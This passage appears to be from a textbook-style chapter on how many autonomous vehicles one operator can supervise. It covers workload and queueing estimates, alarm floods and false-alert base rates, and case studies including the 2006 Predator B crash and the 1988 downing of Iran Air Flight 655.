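An operator's utilisation is the share of time they spend busy with tasks. The perfect rotation of six aircraft means a utilisation of 100%, and a simple queue shows why nobody should plan for that. Suppose requests arrive at random, the operator deals with them in order, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, if u is the utilisation, then

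average wait = average time per request × u / (1 − u)

| Utilisation | Average wait when requests take 30 seconds on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 60% | 45 seconds |
| 70% | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| 95% | 9 minutes 30 seconds |

Raising the share of time the operator is busy from 60% to 70% adds 25 seconds to the wait, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds two and a half minutes. The operator can clear a backlog only in spare time, and has half as much of it at 90% as at 80%.

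The same formula shows how much careful checking lengthens the wait when an operator is busy. The search operator receives a recommendation every 144 seconds on average. If each one takes 100 seconds to deal with, the operator is busy 69% of the time and a recommendation waits a little under four minutes on average. If the operator spends another 20 seconds on each one looking for fog, the average wait rises to ten minutes, and an operator with a growing queue will be tempted to skip that check.

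Waits in a small fleet are shorter than the table suggests, because an aircraft that is already waiting cannot join the queue again. If the 150 and 30 seconds are averages of times that vary at random, four aircraft keep the operator busy 60% of the time and wait 19 seconds on average. With six aircraft, the operator is busy 81% of the time and the average wait is 43 seconds. With ten, the wait is just over two minutes. The 20 seconds in the fan-out example is therefore about right for four aircraft. A planner who started from six would have to enter 43 seconds, and the formula would then give only three aircraft.

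### Is 70% a real threshold?

These waits increase smoothly as operators get busier, with no jump at 70%, so any threshold has to come from experiments on people. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In one of them, published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, and the researchers concluded that 70% was a valid threshold.

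The experiment is good evidence that people have a limit, but weaker evidence that the limit is 70% busy time. It tested only three fleet sizes, so it shows only roughly where performance declines. Operators with 16 missiles also had more to remember than those with 12, so busy time may not have caused the decline.

Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment suggests that utilisation does not capture the largest source of delay. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on missions to destroy air defences. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed help averaged 264 seconds. This second kind made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The researchers counted it only when mouse clicks gave no sign that the operator was doing anything else, so an operator can have low utilisation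 and still leave an aircraft waiting for minutes.

Including all the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software did. The reduction was smallest when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The operators who struggled most had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the ranking may not hold up in a larger study, but the result is a useful warning that a tool for managing workload also gives the operator another task.

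A 70% limit is best used as a planning allowance that leaves room for the queue. Designers still have to check whether the operator notices which vehicle needs help. An average can also hide 15 dangerous minutes. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) turned fan-out into a model that predicts supervision failures as they develop.

### Experiments with cars and drones

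Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to twelve. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the estimates vary mainly because most experiments mix watching vehicles with intervening, and interventions vary greatly in length and difficulty. Its own experiment tested only watching. Twenty-four people monitored between three and nine driverless cars in a simulated suburb and decided which ones to hand to a separate remote driver. Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People with only three cars tended to micromanage by handing over cars that did not need help.

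The paper's abstract describes temporary surges to nine cars as manageable "without significant performance degradation", but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably". Both could be true, since a noticeable drop may not be statistically significant with only 24 people. Staffing a control room on the more optimistic reading would be unwise.

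Coventry University also gives an average response time of 13 seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 175 metres in that time, so such a supervisor can help a car stuck behind a parked lorry but cannot prevent a sudden collision. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote driving, mentions commercial proposals for much larger fleets, with one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. It argues that divided attention and communication delays leave that person less able to step in on time.

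Fleet size also changes during a shift, as aircraft fail or a colleague hands some over. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. In each clip one drone vanished, and people reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When a swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to rate their workload as equal to or higher than when the swarm had stayed at the smaller size. When it had just grown by two, they tended to rate their workload as equal to or lower than when it had stayed at the larger size. With changes of eight or more, these differences in ratings faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

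Hunt and colleagues attribute the first pattern to effort that lingers after a harder period, and suggest that a large change resets it. People may instead simply anchor each rating on their previous one. Either way, the paper's advice to add vehicles gradually is sensible, because large increases lowered accuracy. But the evidence is weak for real operations, because spotting a missing dot in a short clip involves no planning or decisions.

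One operator can supervise a larger fleet when the aircraft are more autonomous. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a collaboration between Oregon State University and the drone-delivery company Wing, found that pilots' estimated workload did not approach the overload threshold in any of its three conditions.

### One person and a hundred robots

The most ambitious test of fan-out came from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team held its final field exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town that the army uses for training. A "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset sent small aircraft and ground robots to survey buildings, find hidden targets and deal with simulated enemies.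 *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which aimed to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%, were in the overload range. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, but was usually brief. The worst shift was on a day when distinguished visitors came. The commander rated their stress at the maximum beforehand and launched as many vehicles as possible. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of estimates showed overload, and the day's longest spell of overload, 3 minutes 35 seconds, came soon after the visit.

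The commander could not have controlled the robots one at a time. By the fan-out formula, if each of 100 robots needed 30 seconds of attention, each would have to run alone for 99 × 30 seconds, or about 50 minutes, but the aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander could supervise so many because the software did the routine work. An aircraft with a low battery could call its own replacement, and the commander could order a group to survey a building without choosing the aircraft. On the visitors' day, the opening plan had eight group orders for dozens of vehicles. The number of group orders seems a better measure of the commander's workload than the number of robots.

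In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that workload spiked while a commander prepared an order and dropped after it went out. On the visitors' day, many spikes came when aircraft blocked each other's paths and the commander wrote new orders to free them. Fleet size therefore matters most when robots get in each other's way or need individual help.

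The trial does not show that a newly hired operator could do the same. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety and ran the computer that relayed the orders. Two commanders worked together on the shift with the most vehicles, 140 real and 60 simulated. On other days, simulated enemies disabled many robots early, so the commander supervised fewer active robots than had set out.

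The measurements also have gaps. No eye tracker fitted inside the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, using average values from a model of another task. The noise meter kept failing, and stress seems to have raised some of the estimates. Most importantly, the trial measured the commanders' workload but not what they overlooked. It is good evidence that one expert with a support crew can direct a very large swarm without long periods of overload, but it does not show how many of the swarm's mistakes that expert would catch.

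### Tasks that compete and tasks that fit together

Two tasks that each take 30% of an operator's time may not add up to a 60% workload. In his multiple resource theory, the psychologist Christopher Wickens argues that people have several partly separate mental resources, so two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. He distinguishes seeing from hearing, spatial from verbal material, and taking in or thinking about information from responding to it. Within vision, he also distinguishes detailed central vision from peripheral vision.

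While the search operator scans a camera picture for the boat, they have to look away to read a typed message from the coordinator. A spoken message interferes less because the operator can keep scanning while listening. Two spoken messages at once would be worse than either.

Interfaces can also convey information through touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites one meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which adding touch helped most under high workload. In the paper's own experiment, 18 people watched for vehicles converging on a simulated car or drone. A vest that vibrated on the side of the danger improved their ratings of their own awareness without raising workload, whether or not they could also see the screens. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge earlier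 evidence that the questionnaire used for these awareness ratings tracks confidence more closely than accurate knowledge.

Presenting tasks through different senses reduces interference but does not eliminate it. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, people gave their second answer late even though one stimulus was a tone they heard and the other was a digit they saw.

Fan-out also assumes all the vehicles are alike. *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* reports two experiments in which people had lower situation awareness when they worked with different types of autonomous system than with several of the same type. If uncrewed boats replaced two of the search aircraft, the operator would still have four vehicles but would have to keep track of two sets of fuel limits, speeds and likely faults.

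### The cost of switching

When operators switch tasks, they must drop one set of facts and rules and recall another. In simple laboratory tasks, this adds a few tenths of a second, and practice or warning shortens the delay but usually doesn't eliminate it. Returning to an interrupted task can also cause errors. In a 2014 study by Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick, people carried out a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which they then lost their place.

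A search operator who turns from aircraft 2 to aircraft 3 has to recall where aircraft 3 was going, why, and what looked wrong last time. Nobody has a good estimate of how long this takes in real supervision. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to include this time as a separate kind of waiting, but their software recorded mouse clicks, which don't show when an operator has finished recalling the situation, so their data include it in the interaction time.

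Even a small delay matters because it recurs on every visit. Suppose the operator also takes over the radio, and the extra interruptions add ten seconds to the time needed to recall each aircraft's situation. The interaction time rises from 30 to 40 seconds, and the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.75 even if no aircraft has to wait for attention. The radio calls themselves take additional time. Letting the operator deal with everything about one aircraft in a single visit would help, as long as nothing urgent is waiting elsewhere.

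### One lever with two jobs

Merging tasks can also create mode errors like the one with the GPS receiver in Afghanistan, such as when designers save space or money by having one control do two jobs. One example is the crash of a Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft, near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published its findings in 2007.

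US Customs and Border Protection was using the aircraft to watch the Mexican border at night. A pilot flew it from one console in a ground station, while a second person worked the camera from a nearly identical console next to it. Either console could fly the aircraft, and the same lever did different things depending on whether its console was set to control the aircraft or the camera.

| Position of the lever | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console works the camera |
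|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel flows to the engine | The camera's iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel is off and the engine stops | The iris stays as it is |
| Back | The propeller blades turn edge-on to the air | The iris closes |

The middle position was normal for the camera and disastrous for flying. The accident then unfolded as follows.

1. The pilot's console locked up. This was a familiar fault, with nine lockups in the previous three months, two of them on the day of the flight before take-off.
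2. The pilot decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist required the pilot to match its controls to those of the first console before switching, which meant moving the lever forward. The pilot did not use the checklist.
3. Control passed to the second console with the lever still in the middle, and the fuel supply to the engine shut off.
4. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not work out why.
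5. The pilot deliberately cut the data link. Without a link, the aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a preset route until the crew regained contact.
6. With no engine power, it could not climb. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and the crew never regained contact.
7. The aircraft hit the ground in a sparsely populated area at about 3:50 a.m. Nobody was hurt.

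The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the ground station. The pilot had more than 500 hours on an earlier Predator but only 27 on this model. The pilot was allowed to fly it only with an instructor present, but the instructor was in another building.

The pilot's omission was an error, but the design made it easy to commit and hard to diagnose. The lever's meaning could change without anyone touching it, and the only protection was a checklist that the pilot had to remember when the screen froze. A frozen console could easily suggest a communications failure, for which cutting the link was a reasonable remedy. But cutting the link could not help with a stopped engine, and it left the crew unable to correct the lever.

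The NTSB recommended changes to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. The simplest would be to give the engine a dedicated control. If the consoles had to stay interchangeable, the software could block a transfer of control while the levers were in different positions, or keep the engine running until the pilot confirmed a shutdown. Measuring the pilot's utilisation would not have revealed the problem, because it came from a shared lever and not from a lack of time.

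### Too little to do

Giving the operator as few tasks as possible and automating the rest, a tempting response to Nogales, can also lead to errors. The people in Coventry who watched only three cars intervened needlessly, and operators who are inactive for longer may miss events that matter. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, as a stand-in for watching a radar screen. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

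Automation adds to the problem by removing the activity that keeps operators informed. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) imagine a warship team in which designers automate two people's roles and ask one person to monitor both. This appears to save a post, but the monitor has to take over when the automation fails, which is likely to happen in the most complicated situations, such as after battle damage. By then the monitor may not have followed events and may be out of practice. Frizell and Weir also see a paradox in that the more often automation works alone, the more labour it saves but the less experience the operator gets.

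More automation improves performance while the system works but worsens it when the system fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. It found that more automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but worsened situation awareness and people's handling of failures. The losses were most marked when automation moved from presenting information to choosing or carrying out actions.

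More recent research on driving supports the same conclusion. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving were slower to recognize hazards than people driving themselves. Those using automation also overestimated how aware and ready they were, so asking operators whether they feel ready to take over is a poor safeguard.

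Studies of realistic work have given less clear results. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they did not find the trade-off when they tested licensed nuclear operators in full control-room simulators. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex workplaces. Professional operators have long training, work in crews and know the plant well enough to notice trouble in other ways.

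Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because more automation had not clearly improved routine performance in the simulators. The theory predicts worse performance when automation fails only where it has improved routine performance. The reply is logically fair, but if realistic automation often brings no clear gain, the lumberjack effect will apply to fewer workplaces than the laboratory results suggest. A decisive experiment would give professionals automation that helps them considerably, let them use it for weeks and then make it fail without warning. Until someone runs it, a designer should treat slow takeover as a likely risk to test for, not a certainty.

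One possible remedy is to move tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of such adaptive automation and found that workload fell by about half a standard deviation, while measures of safety and failure handling improved by about 0.3 standard deviations. But some studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and others with manual work, so these averages do not isolate the benefit of giving tasks back to the operator. None of the studies measured whether operators kept their skills over the long term.

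### Merging, splitting or automating tasks

A designer can combine these findings in the following procedure, using the rescue service as an example. The figures are invented.

1. **List the work of the busiest hour.** Include the jobs that come back to the operator when automation fails, and the time needed to pick up each thread. Suppose the search operator spends 60 seconds on a recommendation every 144 seconds (42% of the time), 45 seconds on a radio call every five minutes (15%), and 40 seconds on sending an aircraft home for fuel every four minutes (17%).

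2. **Add up the busy time and look for peaks.** The total here is 73%, slightly above the planning limit, before the operator has watched a single camera picture without being prompted. The average also assumes that the jobs are unrelated. Bad weather would bring more radio calls, earlier fuel stops and more doubtful recommendations all at once.

3. **Look for conflicts between tasks.** Merge two jobs only if they leave enough spare time at the peak and do not need the same eyes, ears or hands at the same moment. If a shared control changes its meaning between them, separate the controls first.

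4. **Automate the jobs with clear rules and visible failures.** Sending aircraft home for fuel is a good candidate, because the rule is simple and the map can show an aircraft that has not turned back. Automating it brings the total down to 57%. Judging whether fog hid the sea is a poor candidate if the aid has already shown that it cannot do so reliably. People also need a way to correct the machine. In *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), a team that had designed its underground robots to run with very little human help found during a field trial that they sometimes reported objects in the wrong places. The human supervisor was the one who noticed.

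5. **If there is still too much work, split it without separating decisions from their evidence.** Giving two operators two aircraft each keeps every camera picture with the person who approves the recommendation. Giving one operator all the cameras and the other all the approvals would look just as tidy on a staffing chart, but the person marking squares as searched would no longer see the fog. Any split also creates messages between the two people, and these belong in the busy-time total.

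6. **Work out what happens when each automated job fails.** Estimate how long the operator needs to notice, understand and act, and compare this with the time available. If an aircraft has four minutes of spare fuel and the operator needs five to discover that it has not turned back, saving 40 seconds on every normal fuel stop is no compensation. The aircraft needs a safe response of its own, such as heading for the nearest landing place.

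7. **Check the quietest hour as well.** If the operator has almost nothing to do, give them a real part of the search, such as planning the next few squares by hand, or another aircraft if the busy hours allow it. Pressing a button every few minutes to prove that they are awake would keep the operator busy without telling them anything about the search.

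## Choosing what to display and when to interrupt

An operator with a manageable set of jobs can still fail because the screen shows the wrong information. A search aircraft can transmit hundreds of readings, and the easiest screen to build shows all of them, grouped by sensor. Puscas describes this as the older, technology-centred approach, in which interfaces reflected what the engineers considered essential. The alternative is to list the information the operator needs for each decision and design the screen around that list.

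### From decisions to a screen

For the search, part of the list might look like this.

| Decision | What the operator needs to know | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a square as searched? | Whether the camera could see the water | The camera picture, its time and the visibility |
| Send an aircraft home? | Whether it can finish its square and still get back | Minutes of spare flying time, and how fast they are falling |
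| Move an aircraft to another square? | Where the boat could have drifted, and what nobody has seen | The drift area, with unseen and badly seen squares marked |

The table omits engine temperature and battery voltage, although the aircraft sends both. It includes spare flying time, which no sensor measures but the software can calculate from fuel, wind and the distance home. Puscas gives a similar example from studies of reconnaissance drones, where operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers worked on interfaces that removed direct control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

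Designers build such a list by observing and interviewing operators and reviewing past incidents. The list will still miss decisions that nobody foresaw, so the remaining data should be one click away. David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines work together, has compared using a computer display to looking through a keyhole, because people see only a small part of a large system and may not know where to look next. To reduce that risk, the main screen should at least mark any aircraft whose hidden engine readings have become abnormal.

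Some evidence supports being selective about what to highlight. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared two aids for reading military scenes. One highlighted every person and vehicle, and the other highlighted only the relevant elements. People identified the important elements better with the second aid.

The interface should place facts close together on the screen when the operator must combine them for one decision. Psychologists call this the proximity compatibility principle. It is consistent with the memory experiments in which people recalled items better when related ones were presented together. Grouping by task would put the fog picture beside the button that marks the square as searched, rather than on a separate camera page.

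### Trends, ages and sources

Suppose aircraft 3 has 40% of its fuel left and must land with 10%. At its normal rate of 20 percentage points an hour, it can fly for another 90 minutes. If a leak doubles the rate, it has 45 minutes. The fuel gauge reads 40% in both cases, so an operator can detect the leak only by remembering an earlier reading and when they took it. A small graph or arrow showing the trend removes the need to remember. The designer still has to choose the period it covers, since an arrow based on the last five seconds will flicker and one based on the last hour will hide a new leak.

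Experiments on recovering from interruptions support showing changes explicitly. In 2005, Mark St. John, Harvey Smallman and Daniel Manes tested people on a simulated naval monitoring task and found that a table of recent changes helped them more than an instant replay of what they had missed. A replay contains the same changes, but people still have to find them.

An old reading can also look exactly like a new one, as the database entry for the school at Minab apparently did. Adding a time is not always enough. In 2012, after investigating fatal accidents, the NTSB warned pilots that the age shown on cockpit weather radar images was the time since a computer had assembled the image. The radar observations in it could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown. On the search map, likewise, "14:10" should be when the camera saw the water, not when the operator clicked "searched".

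The source of the information, here a camera or only a planned route, matters as much as its age. Printing both on every square would clutter the map, so the map could fade old squares as well as hatching doubtful ones, and show the exact details when the operator clicks on a square.

### How many alerts an operator can answer

An alert takes attention from whatever the operator is doing, so designers need a limit on how many they send. The best-known limits come from the process industry, which includes refineries, chemical plants and power stations. They are set out in EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users, and in ISA-18.2, an American standard of 2009. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both and defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that needs no action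 belongs in a log.

The same guidance describes an alarm flood as a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because the two thresholds differ, a rate that fluctuates around ten does not count as a series of separate floods.

ABB, which makes control systems, summarizes EEMUA's targets as less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE (2021) also lists a target of less than 1% of the time in alarm flood. Emerson, another manufacturer, gives a looser average of one or two alarms per operator every ten minutes and recommends action when the rate exceeds three. Emerson also suggests making only about 5% of alarms high priority.

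The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's figures with those of real plants.

| | EEMUA | Oil and gas | Petrochemical | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average alarms still active | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

In the power plants, 2,000 alarms a day average nearly 14 every ten minutes. If one operator received them all, an ordinary shift would have counted as a flood. These figures are at least 15 years old, but a later guide from the Energy Institute (2016) says that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude.

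In the alarm flood before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official investigation. The refinery had set 87% of its alarms to high priority, so the priority label could not help them choose which alarms to handle first.

The limits come largely from industrial experience, and attention does not change abruptly at the eleventh alarm, but they are still a useful guide for other kinds of work. At one alarm every ten minutes, the search operator would receive 48 in a shift. The operator already answers 200 recommendations per shift, or about four every ten minutes. These are not alarms, but each requires a response, which leaves little capacity for additional alerts.

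### When most alerts are false

Reducing the number of alerts is hard when the hazard is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of safe cases, and one case in 10,000 is hazardous. A million cases contain 100 hazards, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe cases, or 9,999. The share of alerts that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

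or about one in a hundred. The detector is not a poor one. Its sensitivity, or d′, is about 4.7, against 2.6 for the careful operators in the earlier example. It produces so many false alerts because there are so many safe cases to be wrong about.

Catching the last 1% of hazards would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting false alerts from 1% of safe cases to 0.01% would make half the alerts correct. Requiring a second, independent detector of the same quality to confirm each alert would do almost as well. But if the second detector in effect copied the first one half the time, only about 2% of the confirmed alerts would be correct.

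The same detector would be very useful where errors are common. Five per cent of the search aid's recommendations are wrong. A detector of this quality that looked for them would raise about 12 alerts a shift, and 84% of those alerts would be right. Designers should therefore estimate how common the hazard is (its base rate) before they buy a detector because of its accuracy.

People learn how often an alarm is right. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who did this with the one-in-10,000 hazard would answer one alert in a hundred, and so would ignore about 98 of the 99 hazards the detector caught.

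Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when there is no alert. In a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, false alarms weakened both, although one would expect them to weaken only compliance and missed hazards to weaken reliance.

Field evidence is more reassuring. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues studied 495 collision alerts at American air traffic control centres, nearly half of them false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts neglected the true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, probably because they were already following the aircraft on radar. The search operator lacks this advantage if the alert is their only reason to look at an aircraft.

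Removing an alert can also cause needless action. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), remote operators supervised driverless cars with a display that timed each stop and gave a visual alert after ten seconds. Operators were more likely to intervene without the alert, although the researchers had expected them to miss more necessary interventions. The researchers' explanation is that clear feedback reassured operators that waiting was acceptable. If so, operators who have an alert are also reassured when it does not appear, and that reassurance will be wrong whenever the detector misses something.

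### Graded alerts

A graded alert separates borderline cases from obvious ones, which a yes-or-no alert treats alike. Suppose the detector in the one-in-10,000 example gives each case a score, and the scores for safe and hazardous cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The designer keeps the original threshold for a "caution" and adds a stricter one for a "warning", which only 0.01% of safe cases reach.

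| Level | Hazards flagged per million cases | Safe cases flagged | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 82 | 100 | 45% |
| Caution | 17 | 9,899 | 0.2% |

Grading gives the operator 182 warnings that deserve an immediate look and contain most of the hazards, although the detector itself is no better than before. Sounding an alarm for all 9,916 cautions as well would undo most of the benefit of grading, but ignoring them would leave 17 hazards unanswered. One compromise is to sound the warnings and mark the cautions silently on the map, where the operator can take them into account when already deciding about that square.

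In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues found that people could use alarms showing several levels of likelihood without taking attention away from another task. In driving research cited by Wang and colleagues, two-stage warnings improved awareness and reduced stress compared with single alerts. Those stages show how soon the driver must act, not how likely the hazard is, so the result supports early notice more than grading by likelihood. More levels are also harder to learn, and operators can easily forget the difference between levels three and four.

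### The last seven minutes of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

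| Time (GMT) | Altitude in the ship's system | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet | Radar detects the airliner 47 nautical miles away |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code, and a colleague labels the track "F-14", a fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 to 8,500 feet | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
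| 06:53 | 10,500 to 12,000 feet | Late in this minute, the captain starts to hear that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner climbed throughout. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that the first official account described it as diving from an altitude of 7,000 to 9,000 feet. Some later summaries also differ from the tapes. Puscas, for example, writes that the display gave controllers the impression of a descent while the aircraft was moving away from the ship. In the Navy's record, it was climbing and approaching the ship, and the operators' consoles showed the correct altitude.

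The misidentification began with a reading whose source was unclear. Aircraft answer a radio query with a code, and the airliner sent only a type of code that any aircraft can send. An operator had aimed the query at the airport as the airliner left, and it stayed aimed there for almost 90 seconds instead of following the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator attributed that code to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. A label on the shared screen soon showed this identification without the doubtful evidence behind it.

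The track number changed because the *Vincennes* and another ship, USS *Sides*, had each numbered the same aircraft. The system correctly merged the two tracks and kept the number from the *Sides*. Three minutes later, a British ship's data used the old number, 4474, for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then typed 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft. *The Vincennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, uses Fogarty's data to examine how much such a mix-up could have contributed to the incident.

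One operator opened track 4474 for five seconds while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. A different operator later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, when its speed was about 380. The similar figures suggest a mix-up between the two aircraft but are far from proving one. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and ruled out a crossover between tracks on the data link. Someone could still have typed the old number, but whoever gave the captain the falling altitudes also gave roughly correct ranges for the airliner, which was about 100 miles closer than the other aircraft.

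### How much was the display to blame?

The cruiser's large screens showed the aircraft's position, course and speed, but its altitude appeared only as a number on each operator's console. To tell that the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to select its track, read the number and compare it with an earlier one. The captain's screen was set up for the gunboats, and he relied on what his officers told him about the aircraft.

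Fogarty put more weight on stress and expectation. After hearing about the F-14, the crew member who reported the descent seems to have unconsciously interpreted the data to fit an attack, an error the investigation called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had heard warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the ship was firing its guns and turning sharply. An inexperienced officer pressed the wrong button five times when prompted to choose a weapon. *Time* magazine covered early leaks from the investigation under the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

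This diagnosis is plausible but partly a reconstruction, since the Navy's medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the crew member may have confused range, which really was falling, with altitude, or called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. Either mistake could have come from the layout of the console or from an unlabelled number spoken over a noisy circuit, even without any belief about an attack.

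Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the false altitude was unlikely to have been decisive. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and the ship had announced two minutes earlier that it intended to engage.

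The *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Two of its crew members saw the aircraft climbing and thought it was a pilgrimage flight. But the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards it, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of displays from those of fear.

Most likely, expectation started the error and the display made it harder to catch. An arrow on the large screen showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have let everyone check the shouted altitudes at a glance. It might not have saved the airliner, because a climbing fighter could still attack. Marking the source of the military code might have helped more, since the mistake about the code came almost four minutes before the captain turned the key and shaped how people heard everything afterwards. Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the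 large screen, and Fogarty recommended linking the query to the selected aircraft. The Pentagon planned display changes and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Can a simple screen make a complex system manageable?

After visiting a mock-up of the cruiser's control room, Crowe wrote that the captain should have "some way of separating crucial information from other data". Many designers share this hope. They argue that good design can make a complex system manageable, and that much of what overwhelms operators comes from the screen itself. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the crew had the unnecessary work of comparing altitudes from memory.

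Puscas cites Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who object that a cleaner display only hides the complexity. A simple display works until something happens that its designers did not expect. The operator then has to reason about parts of the system that the display has led them to ignore. Crowe's proposal has this weakness, because somebody must decide in advance what is crucial. Puscas adds that a complicated display does not solve the problem either. Operators also need a good understanding of how the system behaves before they use it, which a display cannot give them during an emergency.

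Both sides can cite the search map as evidence. An altitude arrow saves the operator some mental arithmetic and changes direction when the aircraft does. A green square also saves work, but it hides the fog. The critics' objection applies much more to the green square than to the arrow. A designer can test for the problem by listing the ways a simplified symbol could be false and checking whether the screen would look different in each case.

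Ecological interface design is an attempt to satisfy both sides. It shows the physical relationships that govern a system, such as the balance between water entering and leaving a tank, so that an unfamiliar fault appears as a broken relationship. In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues tested such displays on licensed nuclear operators in a simulator. The displays improved awareness mainly during events that the plant's designers had not anticipated. This is encouraging, but the relationships that govern a water tank are easier to draw than those that govern software that recommends where to search.

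### Displays that respond to gaze, and signals by touch

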